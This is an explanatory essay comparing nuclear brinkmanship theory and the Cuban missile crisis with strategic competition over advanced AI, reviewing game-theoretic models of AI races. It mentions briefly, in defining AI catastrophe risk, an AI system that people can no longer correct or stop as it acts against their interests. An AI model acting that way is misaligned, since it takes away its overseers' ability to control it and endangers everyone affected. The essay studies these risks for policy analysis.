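# Disanalogies between nuclear brinkmanship and risk manipulation in AI competition

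## How shared danger became bargaining power in nuclear crises

Brinkmanship means pressuring a rival by deliberately raising a risk of disaster that both sides share. The best-known examples come from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and still came into conflict over places such as Berlin and Cuba. In such a crisis, a government could take a step that made war somewhat more likely and leave its rival to decide whether the dispute was worth the danger. If the rival made a concession to end the danger, the government had used the shared risk as leverage.

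Competitors building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may also share a danger. AI catastrophe risk is the chance that developing or using advanced AI causes a disaster that harms all of them, above all through loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. A company or state that moves faster or uses fewer safeguards because it has a rival may raise that chance for both. This is similar enough to a nuclear crisis to suggest that someone could bargain with the danger. But the two situations also have several disanalogies, or differences that could make the argument fail for AI, and judging them requires some knowledge of how nuclear brinkmanship works and how well it worked.

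### The credibility problem

Strategists of the 1950s and early 1960s foresaw a condition of mutual assured destruction, in which either superpower could absorb a massive nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Neither could then physically defend itself, so each would have to rely on deterring the other. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, the political scientist Powell (2003) finds a basic credibility problem in this arrangement. Suppose a government threatens nuclear war unless its rival withdraws from a disputed city. If the rival stays, the government must choose between losing the city and losing its own country, and it will let the city go. The rival can predict this, so the threat has no effect. A second puzzle is that if both sides can make the harm from a war exceed any possible gain, their weapons should give neither side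 bargaining power over the other.

*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) adds a practical objection to very large threats. A threat's size matters because the threatener may have to carry it out if the opponent defies it, and the disaster may happen by mistake even if the opponent complies. A sensible threatener therefore wants the smallest threat that will work. Nuclear war can't be made small, but a country can threaten a chance of war instead of certain war. A one-in-twenty chance is a much smaller threat for both sides.

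### Threats that leave something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling built his answer on that observation. *The Strategy of Conflict*, published in 1960 and reissued in 1980 (Schelling, 1980), has a chapter called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". This is a threat to take steps that might lead to disaster, where the threatener does not fully control the final outcome. A government that would never choose to start a nuclear war can still choose to enter a confrontation in which one might start. It may put forces on alert, or send ships to face the other side's ships, and mistakes and misread signals could then bring about a war that no leader would order.

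Schelling imagines two mountain climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff, one of whom tries to frighten the other into giving him something. Threatening to jump won't work, because both know the rope would pull them both down. Walking up to the edge won't work either if the ground is firm and the edge is clearly marked. But if the stones are loose and the wind is gusty, each step towards the edge makes him more likely to slip. As Schelling writes in *Arms and Influence* (1966), quoted by Dixit and colleagues, "one can credibly threaten to fall off accidentally by standing near the brink". The second climber now has a reason to give in, provided that the first will then come back from the edge.

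The same book contains a more exact version, a modified game of chess. Besides a win, a loss or a draw, the game can end in disaster, which leaves both players worse off than losing. Under the simplest form of the rule, disaster occurs as soon as one player's queen and the other player's knight have both crossed the centre line. Competent players never cause a disaster, because one of them would have to make the fatal move knowingly. But the rule still affects their play, because whoever gets a knight across first keeps the opposing queen on its own side of the board, as if the rules forbade it to cross.

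Schelling then changed the rules to make disaster a matter of chance rather than a certainty. When a queen and an opposing knight are both across the line, the referee rolls a die. If it comes up one, disaster strikes and the game is over. On any other number, play continues, and the referee rolls again if both pieces are still across after the next move. Each roll carries a one-in-six risk of disaster, about 17%. The chance of getting through n rolls is (5/6)ⁿ, so the accumulated risk reaches 42% after three rolls and 60% after five.

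With the die in place, Black, whose queen was stuck at home, can bring it across even though White's knight is already there. Black accepts a 17% chance of disaster to see whether White will pull the knight back rather than face another roll. White can use the same risk to press Black to withdraw the queen. Each player decides only whether to stay for one more roll, which a rational player might well do, and neither ever chooses to cause the disaster. The die makes this pressure possible, but it also means the game can end in disaster, which it never did under the simpler rule.

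No real crisis fully matches the referee's die. In the game, both players know the odds and watch the roll, and the rolling is certain to stop as soon as either player moves their piece back.

### How much risk a state will run

Powell turned Schelling's idea into a mathematical model of a crisis between two states. The crisis can end in three ways for each state. The state can prevail because the other backs down, and gain w. It can submit and lose s. Or events can go out of control, and it suffers the disaster and loses d, which is at least as large as s. The risk of disaster climbs while the crisis lasts, and each state decides only when to quit.

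Suppose a state could be sure of prevailing if it ran a risk r of disaster. With probability 1 − r it would gain w, and with probability r it would lose d, so running the risk is worth w(1 − r) − dr on average. Submitting is worth −s. The state should therefore accept the risk as long as

w(1 − r) − dr ≥ −s.

Solving for r gives the largest risk that the state would accept in order to prevail. Powell calls this its resolve:

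R = (w + s)/(w + d).

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula and are not Powell's. Suppose prevailing is worth 10, submitting is worth −10, and disaster is worth −190. Resolve is then R = 20/200, or 10%. At a 10% risk of disaster, pressing on is worth 9 − 19 = −10, the same as submitting. At 5% it is worth 9.5 − 9.5 = 0, which is better than submitting, and at 20% it is worth 8 − 38 = −30, which is worse. Changing one number at a time affects resolve as follows.

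| Case | w | s | d | Resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 190 | 10% |
| Prevailing is worth twice as much | 20 | 10 | 190 | 14% |
| Submitting costs twice as much | 10 | 20 | 190 | 15% |
| Disaster costs half as much | 10 | 10 | 95 | 19% |

This resolves the second puzzle. Two equally destructive arsenals need not cancel out, because the two governments may care to different degrees about the matter in dispute, and the one that cares more will run more risk for it. The last row of the table also applies to missile defence, the subject of Powell's article, which would lower d for the United States. In his model, a partly effective defence makes the United States push harder against a resolute smaller nuclear state. The defence also makes it less clear which side has more resolve, and the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States rises. That probability falls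 below its original level only when the defence is close to perfect.

A state's resolve limits how much risk it will accept, and the course of a crisis depends on the resolve of both states. Powell compares the crisis to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. In an ordinary auction only the highest bidder pays, but in brinkmanship both states bear the risk set by the lower bid. If one state will let the risk climb to 3% and the other to 5%, the crisis continues until the risk reaches 3%, when the less willing state quits. The other state wins, but both have run a 3% risk of destruction, and the loser has gained nothing from it.

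If the states in such an auction know which of them is more resolute, even without knowing by how much, the less resolute one can see that it will be outlasted at every level of risk. It does better to give way at the start, so there is no crisis. Crises happen only when the balance of resolve is unclear and each government can hope the other will quit first. As neither quits, each learns that its opponent is tougher than it had supposed. A reputation for toughness is valuable because a rival who believes in it will bid less.

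Uncertainty also explains why states stop far short of their ceiling. In Powell's main example, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%. It would accept a 10% risk if that made victory certain, but holding on a little longer only makes victory somewhat more likely. With the invented payoffs above, the state gains 20, the difference between prevailing and submitting, if the rival quits during the extra time. If disaster comes instead, it loses 180 more than it would have lost by submitting. So holding on is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival quits in the next stretch is at least roughly nine times the added risk of disaster. That is rarely the case once most irresolute opponents would already have quit.

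The 1.5% figure depends on the beliefs that Powell assumed, and he offers his parameter values only as suggestive. He also assumes that payoffs stay fixed throughout the crisis and that neither government can slow or speed up the rise in risk. In his model, the governments' decisions depend on the level of risk rather than the time elapsed, so a faster rise in risk only makes them quit sooner.

### The Cuban missile crisis

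The standard example of brinkmanship is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. That summer and autumn the Soviet Union had begun to place missiles in Cuba with ranges of 1,100 and 2,200 miles, enough to reach Washington and most large American cities. It had hoped to keep them secret until they were operational. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on October 14 and 15, and President Kennedy saw the pictures on October 16. He gathered a group of advisers, later known as ExComm, who at first considered only a strike on the missile sites, a wider air strike, or an invasion. Most of the group came to favor a naval blockade, which won a straw vote 11 to 6 on October 20.

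Kennedy announced the blockade on television on October 22 and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles already in Cuba. The blockade took effect two days later. This modest step was unlikely to start a nuclear war at once, but it brought armed forces into contact, and their leaders could not supervise in detail how they carried out their orders. Dixit and colleagues interpret the blockade as Kennedy's way of telling the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that neither of them wanted a war, that the blockade had created a risk of one, and that Khrushchev could end the risk by withdrawing the missiles.

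On October 26 Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. On October 27 he sent a second, public letter that also asked for the removal of American missiles from Turkey. The same day a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba, and ExComm prepared an air strike for the following Monday or Tuesday. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would promise not to invade and would quietly remove the missiles in Turkey some months later, so long as Moscow did not mention their removal. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal from Cuba by radio on October 28. Settling the details took until November 20.

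On the day the blockade began, Kennedy put the chance of war at 20%, and he reportedly later put it at between one in three and even. Daniel Ellsberg, who served in one of the working groups, recalled that he and his immediate superiors had thought it was between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. They assumed that Khrushchev had to back down because the United States had far more nuclear weapons. Ellsberg came to believe that the senior people had been right, and that he had not known how far they were losing control of events.

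Dixit and colleagues tried to quantify the whole Cuban missile crisis. They model it as a prolonged game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. The game has thirteen steps, one for each day from October 16 to October 28. A side gains 1 by winning and loses 1 by conceding. In a catastrophe, each side loses somewhere between 0 and 10, and neither knows the other's figure. A tenth of possible opponents would lose less than 1, and they never concede because defeat would be worse for them than catastrophe. Each day, the players who fear catastrophe most drop out, and those who remain face a higher risk. On the last day, disaster is certain unless someone concedes. If a side's rival has an even chance of conceding, that side should itself concede if it would lose more than 2 in a catastrophe.

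The model assumes a daily risk of 1% on the first day, about Kennedy's 20% in the middle of the crisis, and a steep rise over the final Friday and Saturday. For a crisis that lasted that long without a concession, it gives a chance of disaster near 50% on the Saturday alone and near 60% in total, about the same as five rolls of Schelling's die. Its authors call their inputs informed guesses. Varying the maximum cost of catastrophe between 5 and 20 made little difference to the results, but the total follows largely from the assumed daily risks. The 60% is best read as a translation of Kennedy's fears, and of what historians have since found out, into one number rather than as an independent measurement.

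It is harder to say whether the risk of war moved Khrushchev. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose findings Powell cites, concluded that leading American officials thought a nuclear war could start without anyone coldly deciding on it, accepted some risk of this, and consciously used the risk to influence Soviet choices. Trachtenberg and others have also taken both governments' caution as evidence against the brinkmanship model. Powell replies that the model predicts caution, since a state is reluctant to raise the risk and does so because it dislikes giving in even more.

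Soviet behavior only partly fits the brinkmanship account. On October 22, before Kennedy spoke, the Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, resolved that the crisis must not lead to war. By October 25 it was ready to trade the missiles for a promise not to invade Cuba, though it planned to seek a better deal first. It seems to have feared the danger but held out for a few days to see what the United States would offer. But it won both the promise about Cuba and the removal of American missiles from Turkey, and Powell's model has no room for such a bargain because one side must win and the other must lose. In *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2014), Frank Zagare surveyed the game-theoretic accounts and found all of them incomplete or deficient. He judged Schelling's inconsistent with the consensus interpretation of the crisis.

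### The statistical record

A single crisis with a disputed explanation cannot show that nuclear danger generally wins concessions. Two 2013 articles in *International Organization* tested the claim on larger sets of cases and reached opposite conclusions.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues from brinkmanship theory that a state with a larger arsenal than its opponent has more resolve. In Powell's terms, its d is smaller because it expects to suffer less in a war, so it can run a higher risk. Kroenig assembled 52 nuclear crisis dyads (pairs of opposing states) and found that states with nuclear superiority were more likely to win. The result held after he controlled for conventional military strength and for how states select themselves into crises. He also found some support for political stakes affecting who wins.

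In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 that were meant to compel, that is, to make a state change what it was doing or give something up. Most of the threatening states had no nuclear weapons, and the threats of those that did were no more likely to succeed. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats of this kind have a credibility problem because nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing the thing in dispute, and using them would have severe consequences for the state that did so. They allowed that the weapons might still be good for deterrence, which aims to keep a rival from acting in the first place.

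The argument continued on *The Duck of Minerva*, a political science blog, where Kroenig (2013) criticised Sechser and Fuhrmann's claims and they replied. They disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Kroenig asked which side does better when both have nuclear weapons, while Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having them helps a state that makes demands. Nuclear superiority could help in a contest between nuclear powers even if nuclear weapons are generally poor tools for extracting concessions.

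Even the narrower finding may not hold everywhere. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* reports that superiority is associated with victory when the two arsenals are similar in size, but gives no advantage when one is vastly larger. The proposed explanation, which Powell's auction would lead us to expect, is that a state facing annihilation will usually give way before a crisis begins. If it stands firm, backing down would probably threaten its existence too, so it is hard to coerce. The crises in the statistics are therefore an unrepresentative sample, which may omit threats that worked immediately, without a crisis.

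Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), note that studies have found nuclear weapons to have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on the outcome of crises. They find this unsurprising because nuclear crises follow several different logics, and the results depend on which cases researchers choose and how they code them. These studies compare arsenals, threats and outcomes, and from these they infer whether a government gave something up because it feared a rising risk, as Schelling's theory describes. None observes this directly. Anyone who applies brinkmanship to AI is therefore using a well-developed theory whose success in its original setting remains in doubt.

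### What the method requires

Powell names two conditions under which the brinkmanship model may apply to a conflict. Both sides must see some outcome as worse than giving in, and their efforts to get their way must raise the risk of that outcome. These conditions are enough to start the auction, but five more must hold before the danger can produce a concession. Most of the five are built into the situations of the climbers and the chess players. The list draws on Schelling and Powell, though neither of them gives it, and even the Cuban crisis met some of the five only in part.

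1. The danger is recognised. A player who did not know about the die would have no reason to pull back a piece. Ellsberg's working group, which put the chance of war at 1% or less, saw no need for a significant American concession.

2. Giving way relieves the danger. This condition, relief on compliance, is what the threatened party gets for its concession. Dixit and colleagues stress that the threatener must be able to go into reverse quickly. They point to General Curtis LeMay of the US Air Force, who still wanted to attack Cuba after the Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw. If Khrushchev had expected Kennedy to lose that argument, he would have gained nothing by conceding.

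3. Someone can still stop it. The climber's footing has to be unsure, or the threat is not believable, but he must also be able to walk back from the edge. Brinkmanship needs a leader with too little control to rule out an accident and enough control to call the confrontation off.

4. There is time to bargain while the danger rises. Governments in Powell's auction learn about each other by watching who stays in. A risk that jumped from almost nothing to certainty would leave them no chance to learn or to quit. Kennedy had almost a week between seeing the photographs and making his speech, and it was in those days that his advisers moved from an air strike to a blockade.

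5. The parties know whom they are addressing. There are two climbers on the rope, and each knows who is pulling and what he wants. A demand has to reach somebody who is able to grant it. When Khrushchev's two letters did not match, some of Kennedy's advisers wondered whether he was still in charge in Moscow, and the following year the two governments set up a hotline.

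## What it would mean to threaten a rival with AI risk

In a nuclear crisis, the demand was that the rival give way or both sides would stay in danger. The AI counterpart would be a threat to race unless the rival gave way. Racing means developing AI faster, or with fewer safeguards, than one would without a rival. For example, a government might announce that its laboratories would skip safety testing until a rival lifted an export ban on computer chips. The rival would then have to choose between lifting the ban and living with a higher risk of AI catastrophe. That would be brinkmanship in the strict sense, because the rival would have to concede to end a danger that the threatener had raised on purpose.

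### Threats, caution and sabotage

Much of what people write about AI danger as a check on states describes how governments may hold back because they fear the danger, even though nobody is using it to threaten them. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. The danger gave both governments a reason to talk, but neither gained leverage from it. If they agreed to slow down together, each would make the same concession for the same reason.

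Other writers mean a threat to attack a rival's AI project. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Under MAIM, states would derail any rival's attempt at superintelligence by covert sabotage, cyberattack or physical attack. States may adopt such a policy partly because they fear an AI catastrophe, but the rival gives way because it fears war or the loss of its data centres.

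There seems to be no public case of a state or company threatening to race, or to drop safeguards, unless a rival gave something up. Such a threat could have been made privately, as Kennedy's promise to remove missiles from Turkey was, so the lack of a public case doesn't show that there has been none. But American leaders' public statements sound ambitious rather than threatening. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AI at or above human level. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

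The United States has also removed safeguards. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts that Trump rescinded an order that imposed basic safety reporting on AI companies, and that the White House later published an action plan, "Winning the Race", that called for removing barriers to innovation. Nobody had offered to restore the reporting rules in return for a concession from China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the belief behind such measures, which many governments have held since 2022, that dismantling safety oversight will make a country secure by making it dominant.

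Company leaders have given different reasons for hurrying. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to have leverage over the industry's safety standards. This leverage is a leading firm's influence over its industry, and it does not depend on frightening anyone with a disaster. Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to competitors whose AI he distrusted.

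The closest thing to an explicit threat is a proposal in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026). The paper argues that China will never accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. This would put pressure on China through a restriction rather than a higher risk of AI catastrophe.

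### Why a rival may mistake a threat for ambition

The American blockade of Cuba was useful mainly as pressure. It kept further missiles out but could not remove those already there, and every day of it was costly and dangerous. Kennedy kept it in place after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. He ended it on November 20 because he had no reason to continue once the Soviet Union agreed to remove its Il-28 bombers from Cuba as well.

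A developer with nobody to frighten would still have many reasons to move quickly, because a faster AI programme may bring profits, scientific results and military power, and perhaps a decisive advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon.

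This makes a threat hard to recognise. If a government cuts its testing time from six months to two, its rival sees the same thing whether the government wants a concession or just wants to finish sooner. Rivals may also see a threat where none is intended. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that adversaries may see American AI development as such a severe threat that they take extreme preventive action. They suggest that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. If a state has to work to show that its AI programme is not a threat, its rivals will struggle to tell when it is meant as one.

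It also weakens the rival's reason to give way. Suppose the rival lifts its export ban. The racing government now has more chips and wants the prize as much as before. It may keep a promise to restore the testing it had cut, but doing so would slow it down in a race it still hopes to win.

The concession most likely to remove a leading state's reason to hurry is for its rival to leave the race. Tan argues that the leading state could stop worrying about being overtaken and put safety first if it could reliably confirm that its rival would be unable to deploy for a long time. But leaving the race may give the leading state a decisive advantage, so this is also the concession that a rival has most reason to refuse.

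The contrast with nuclear weapons isn't perfect. The Soviet missiles in Cuba both offered a military gain and raised the danger of war, much as racing to build AI does, and Moscow tried to keep them secret, which would defeat the purpose of a threat. AI threats can also be unambiguous. A government could publicly switch off a safety system that wasn't slowing it down, and attach a demand. The danger would then be as plainly deliberate as it was in the blockade, but if the rival refused, the government would have raised its own risk without gaining anything.

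### Tan's model of a race under shared risk

Tan goes further and argues that a shared catastrophe, however large, will not hold back competitors who are already racing. The model has two states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. Whichever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The outcome depends on five quantities:

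- V is the value of a safe AGI.
- I is the leader's investment, which it can't recover.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe, so 1 − π is the probability of catastrophe.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each state.
- S is the follower's share of V if the AGI is safe.

The leader can expect (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. The follower can expect SπV − (1 − π)D. Tan takes S to be about zero, because the winner of this race would dominate the loser. The two payoffs then become

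leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

A state will deploy first if leading is better than following. Both payoffs include the catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when the state compares them. Leading is better when πV > I, or equivalently when V exceeds the threshold V\* = I/π. A larger D makes both positions worse by the same amount, so it doesn't change the state's choice.

For comparison, Tan considers a state that is thinking about a nuclear first strike. V is now the value of a successful strike and I is its cost. The probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate is π, and D is the cost of retaliation. A state that waits survives and gets zero. Striking is worthwhile only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero, so the threshold is

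V\* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With π = 0.5 and I = 10, the nuclear threshold is (10 + 50)/0.5 = 120 when D is 100 and (10 + 500)/0.5 = 1,020 when D is 1,000. The AI threshold is 10/0.5 = 20 in both cases. The last column below gives the value at which deployment would be worthwhile for the two states together, counting the harm to both.

| Cost of catastrophe to each state (D) | Nuclear first strike | Deployment in the AI race | Deployment in the states' joint interest |
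|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 20 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 1,020 | 20 | 2,020 |

Suppose the AGI is worth 60. With D at 100, the leader expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, and the follower expects −50. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but leading is better than following by 20. With D at 1,000, the leader expects −480 and the follower −500, so the difference is still 20. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of the AGI's value in which states deploy at an expected loss. This range is 20 to 120 when D is 100, and 20 to 1,020 when D is 1,000.

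All this rests on an assumption about waiting. In Tan's nuclear case, a state that doesn't strike avoids the catastrophe. In the AI case, the rival deploys anyway and the chance of catastrophe stays the same, since a player who waits has "no impact on the likelihood of global catastrophe". Without that assumption, D comes back. Let h be the chance that a state's restraint leads its rival to hold back too, so that there is neither a prize nor a catastrophe. A state that waits then faces a catastrophe risk of (1 − h)(1 − π), and its threshold for deploying becomes

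V\* = (I + h(1 − π)D)/π.

This threshold equals Tan's AI threshold when h is 0 and the nuclear threshold when h is 1. Tan's paper doesn't include the values in between, but they show how sensitive the result is to h. With D at 1,000, a 10% chance that restraint spreads raises the threshold from 20 to 120, and a 50% chance raises it to 520.

The model also gives a reason to doubt the assumption. Tan makes π rise with the time spent on safety research before deployment. If one state's restraint lets the other take longer, as Tan says it would when the leader can verify that its rival is far behind, waiting does reduce the danger. Tan answers that the model concerns a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to press on. That may accurately describe a late stage, when both states are close to deployment, but it is harder to defend for the years before.

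Tan's comparison also doesn't quite address brinkmanship, because its nuclear formula describes a deliberate first strike. Schelling argued that a government could use the danger of war without ever intending to strike. A brinkman changes the probability of disaster rather than its size. If the chance of a safe AGI fell from 0.5 to 0.25, Tan's AI threshold would rise from 20 to 40. The competitors would be slightly more patient, but only because the AGI was less likely to be worth anything; the added danger of catastrophe would still cancel out.

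A threat to drop safeguards could even speed the rival up. Tan considers a state that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. It gains something extra from deploying first, because it prevents a more dangerous deployment. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium", and it equals D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. The threshold becomes

V\* = (I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self.

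Suppose both states' safety is initially estimated at 0.5. One then threatens to cut its testing, and the other lowers its estimate of the threatener's safety to 0.45. If D is 100, the threatened state's threshold for deploying falls from 20 to 10. If D is 1,000, the threshold falls below zero, and the state would deploy even an AGI of no value to get there first. In a nuclear crisis, the threatened side could end the danger by backing down, but here it may think it can do so only by winning the race.

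### If defeat seems as bad as catastrophe

Powell's formula for resolve, R = (w + s)/(w + d), gives a similar result. Suppose a leader thinks that losing the AI race would be as bad as a catastrophe. The loss from submitting, s, then equals the loss from disaster, d, so R = 1. This leader would accept any risk short of certain disaster rather than lose.

With the invented payoffs used earlier, where w, the gain from prevailing, is 10 and d is 190, resolve rises with the loss from submitting. Resolve is 10% when that loss is 10, 55% when it is 100, and 100% when it is 190.

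The case for racing often relies on a view close to this. An essay on the law and security site Lawfare rejects that case, which it summarises as the claim that the losing nation will be "dominated at best" and may be destroyed in a one-sided war. A popular version of Tan's argument, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, attributes a still stronger view to Washington and Beijing. In this account, both know the technology is unsafe but think guaranteed defeat is worse than a high probability of catastrophe.

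Nobody can extract a concession from a leader with a resolve of 1 by raising the danger, but that leader may be very good at extracting concessions from others. In Powell's model, a state that knows it is less resolute than its rival gives way at the start, so a government would win without a crisis if it convinced its rival that it feared defeat as much as extinction. If both leaders felt this way, neither would quit, and their contest could end only in disaster.

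How much this matters depends on what the threatener asks for. A leader may see losing the whole race as no better than catastrophe, but lifting an export ban is not that bad. For a small concession, s is small, and resolve may be 10% or lower. So the argument doesn't rule out AI brinkmanship over minor matters. In those cases, the harder problem is whether the threatener will slow down once the rival concedes.

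Leaders may also overestimate how much they would lose by coming second. Rendall and colleagues note the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived, and the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. A state that kept its deterrent would lose much less if it came second. Tan suggests changing the stakes directly, through a treaty that guarantees the loser a share of the winner's gains. With π at 0.5 and I at 10, a 25% share would raise the AI threshold from 20 to 40, and a 45% share would raise it to 200. In Powell's terms, the guarantee would reduce s, and with it each side's willingness to run risks.

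### Which game the competitors are playing

Whether a threat to race can work depends on the rival's best reply. Game theorists distinguish several situations by what each side would do if it knew the other's choice.

| Game | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | Both race, though both would prefer mutual restraint |
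| Deadlock | Race | Race | Both race, and both prefer it |
| Trust dilemma, or stag hunt | Hold back | Race | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | Race | Hold back | One races and the other gives way |

Chicken, the game that Dixit and colleagues used to model the Cuban missile crisis, is the only one of the four games in which a threat to race gives the rival a reason to yield. In the other three, the best reply to a racing rival is to race.

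Most of the debate about AI has been over the other three. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each does best by sabotaging the other, although both would grow more if they cooperated. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from the same game. According to Tan, it finds that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* adds that the game becomes deadlock if catastrophe is very unlikely and the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing.

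Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the fullest case for a trust dilemma. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind racing: that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that these same assumptions make a race so dangerous that states should not want one.

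If superintelligence would leave other states defenceless, those states have reason to attack the project before it is finished. Superintelligence could give such an advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when developers would be most likely to lose control of it. Even if its owner kept control, the few people in charge could use it to dominate their own country. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody build it, and would race only if it expected a rival to race.

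Katzke and Futerman recognise that fear can still start a race. In their example, the United States puts its chance of losing control at 10% if it builds superintelligence. If it abstains, it puts the chance that China will build it at 20%, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese domination. It considers those outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But the 20% is an estimate of what China will do, and it would fall if China could show that it was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, such evidence would change nothing, because each state would race whatever the other did.

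The political philosophers Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), likewise compare the competition to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state.

Sceptics reply that the trust is missing. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, predicts that China would sign an AI arms control agreement and cheat, while the United States would mostly comply. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes, but accepts that each side needs enough confidence that the other is constrained. Katzke and Futerman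 argue that this confidence needn't be complete, because the worse a mutual race would be, the more doubt a state can tolerate and still hold back.

### Four strategic worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate which game two states would be in, depending mainly on how bad a loss of control would be. Each state either races or pauses, where pausing means developing with maximum safety. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses develops more slowly but can still win, and its victory carries no such risk. A safe victory has a payoff of 1, and C measures how bad a catastrophe would be on the same scale, so at C = 5 catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe victory is good.

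The answer also depends on the capability gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. Four "worlds" result:

- In Preemption, both states race because they fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe.
- In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause because the danger outweighs anything they could gain by racing.
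- In Subversion, the state in front pauses for fear of catastrophe, and the state behind races in the hope of overtaking it.

The formulas in the paper's appendix show where the boundaries lie. For two equally capable states, they give the following values of C.

| Conditions | Both race if C is below | Each will pause only if the other does | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
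| Winner's advantage 30% smaller, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |

The size of the catastrophe matters here because Roussel and colleagues do not share Tan's assumption about waiting. In their model, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. In the first row of the table, the risk is 15% if both race. If one pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%, and the risk falls only to about 12%. A state will accept a lower chance of winning for such a small reduction in risk only if the catastrophe is very large, which is why C must reach 8.9 before a state will pause whatever its rival does. If both pause, the risk falls to zero, and a much lower C is enough to make mutual pausing stable.

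The same model supports Katzke and Futerman's point about confidence. Under the conditions in the first row, with C at 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure its rival will too. With C at 5, 20% is enough. A greater danger makes restraint easier here, though neither state is threatening the other with it.

None of the four worlds is a game of chicken, but two of them leave some room for leverage. In Trust, a state can say that it will pause if its rival pauses and race otherwise. This threat is credible because racing is the state's best reply to a racing rival. But it can win only mutual restraint, since the rival would be better off racing than pausing alone.

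Subversion comes closer to a one-sided concession. Suppose the leading state would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice. By racing while the leader pauses, the state behind can raise its own chance from 12% to 38%. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the state behind will race and the leader will still prefer to pause. The leader then loses much of its lead because it fears catastrophe. But the state behind has no use for a threat, because it gains by racing and would not stop in return for a modest concession.

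The Lawfare essay argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. Roussel and colleagues find that preemption is strongest when states are nearly equal, because a small sprint can decide the race. Both views can hold if the danger is great enough, since equal states have the most to gain from an agreement but also the most to fear from a partner who breaks it.

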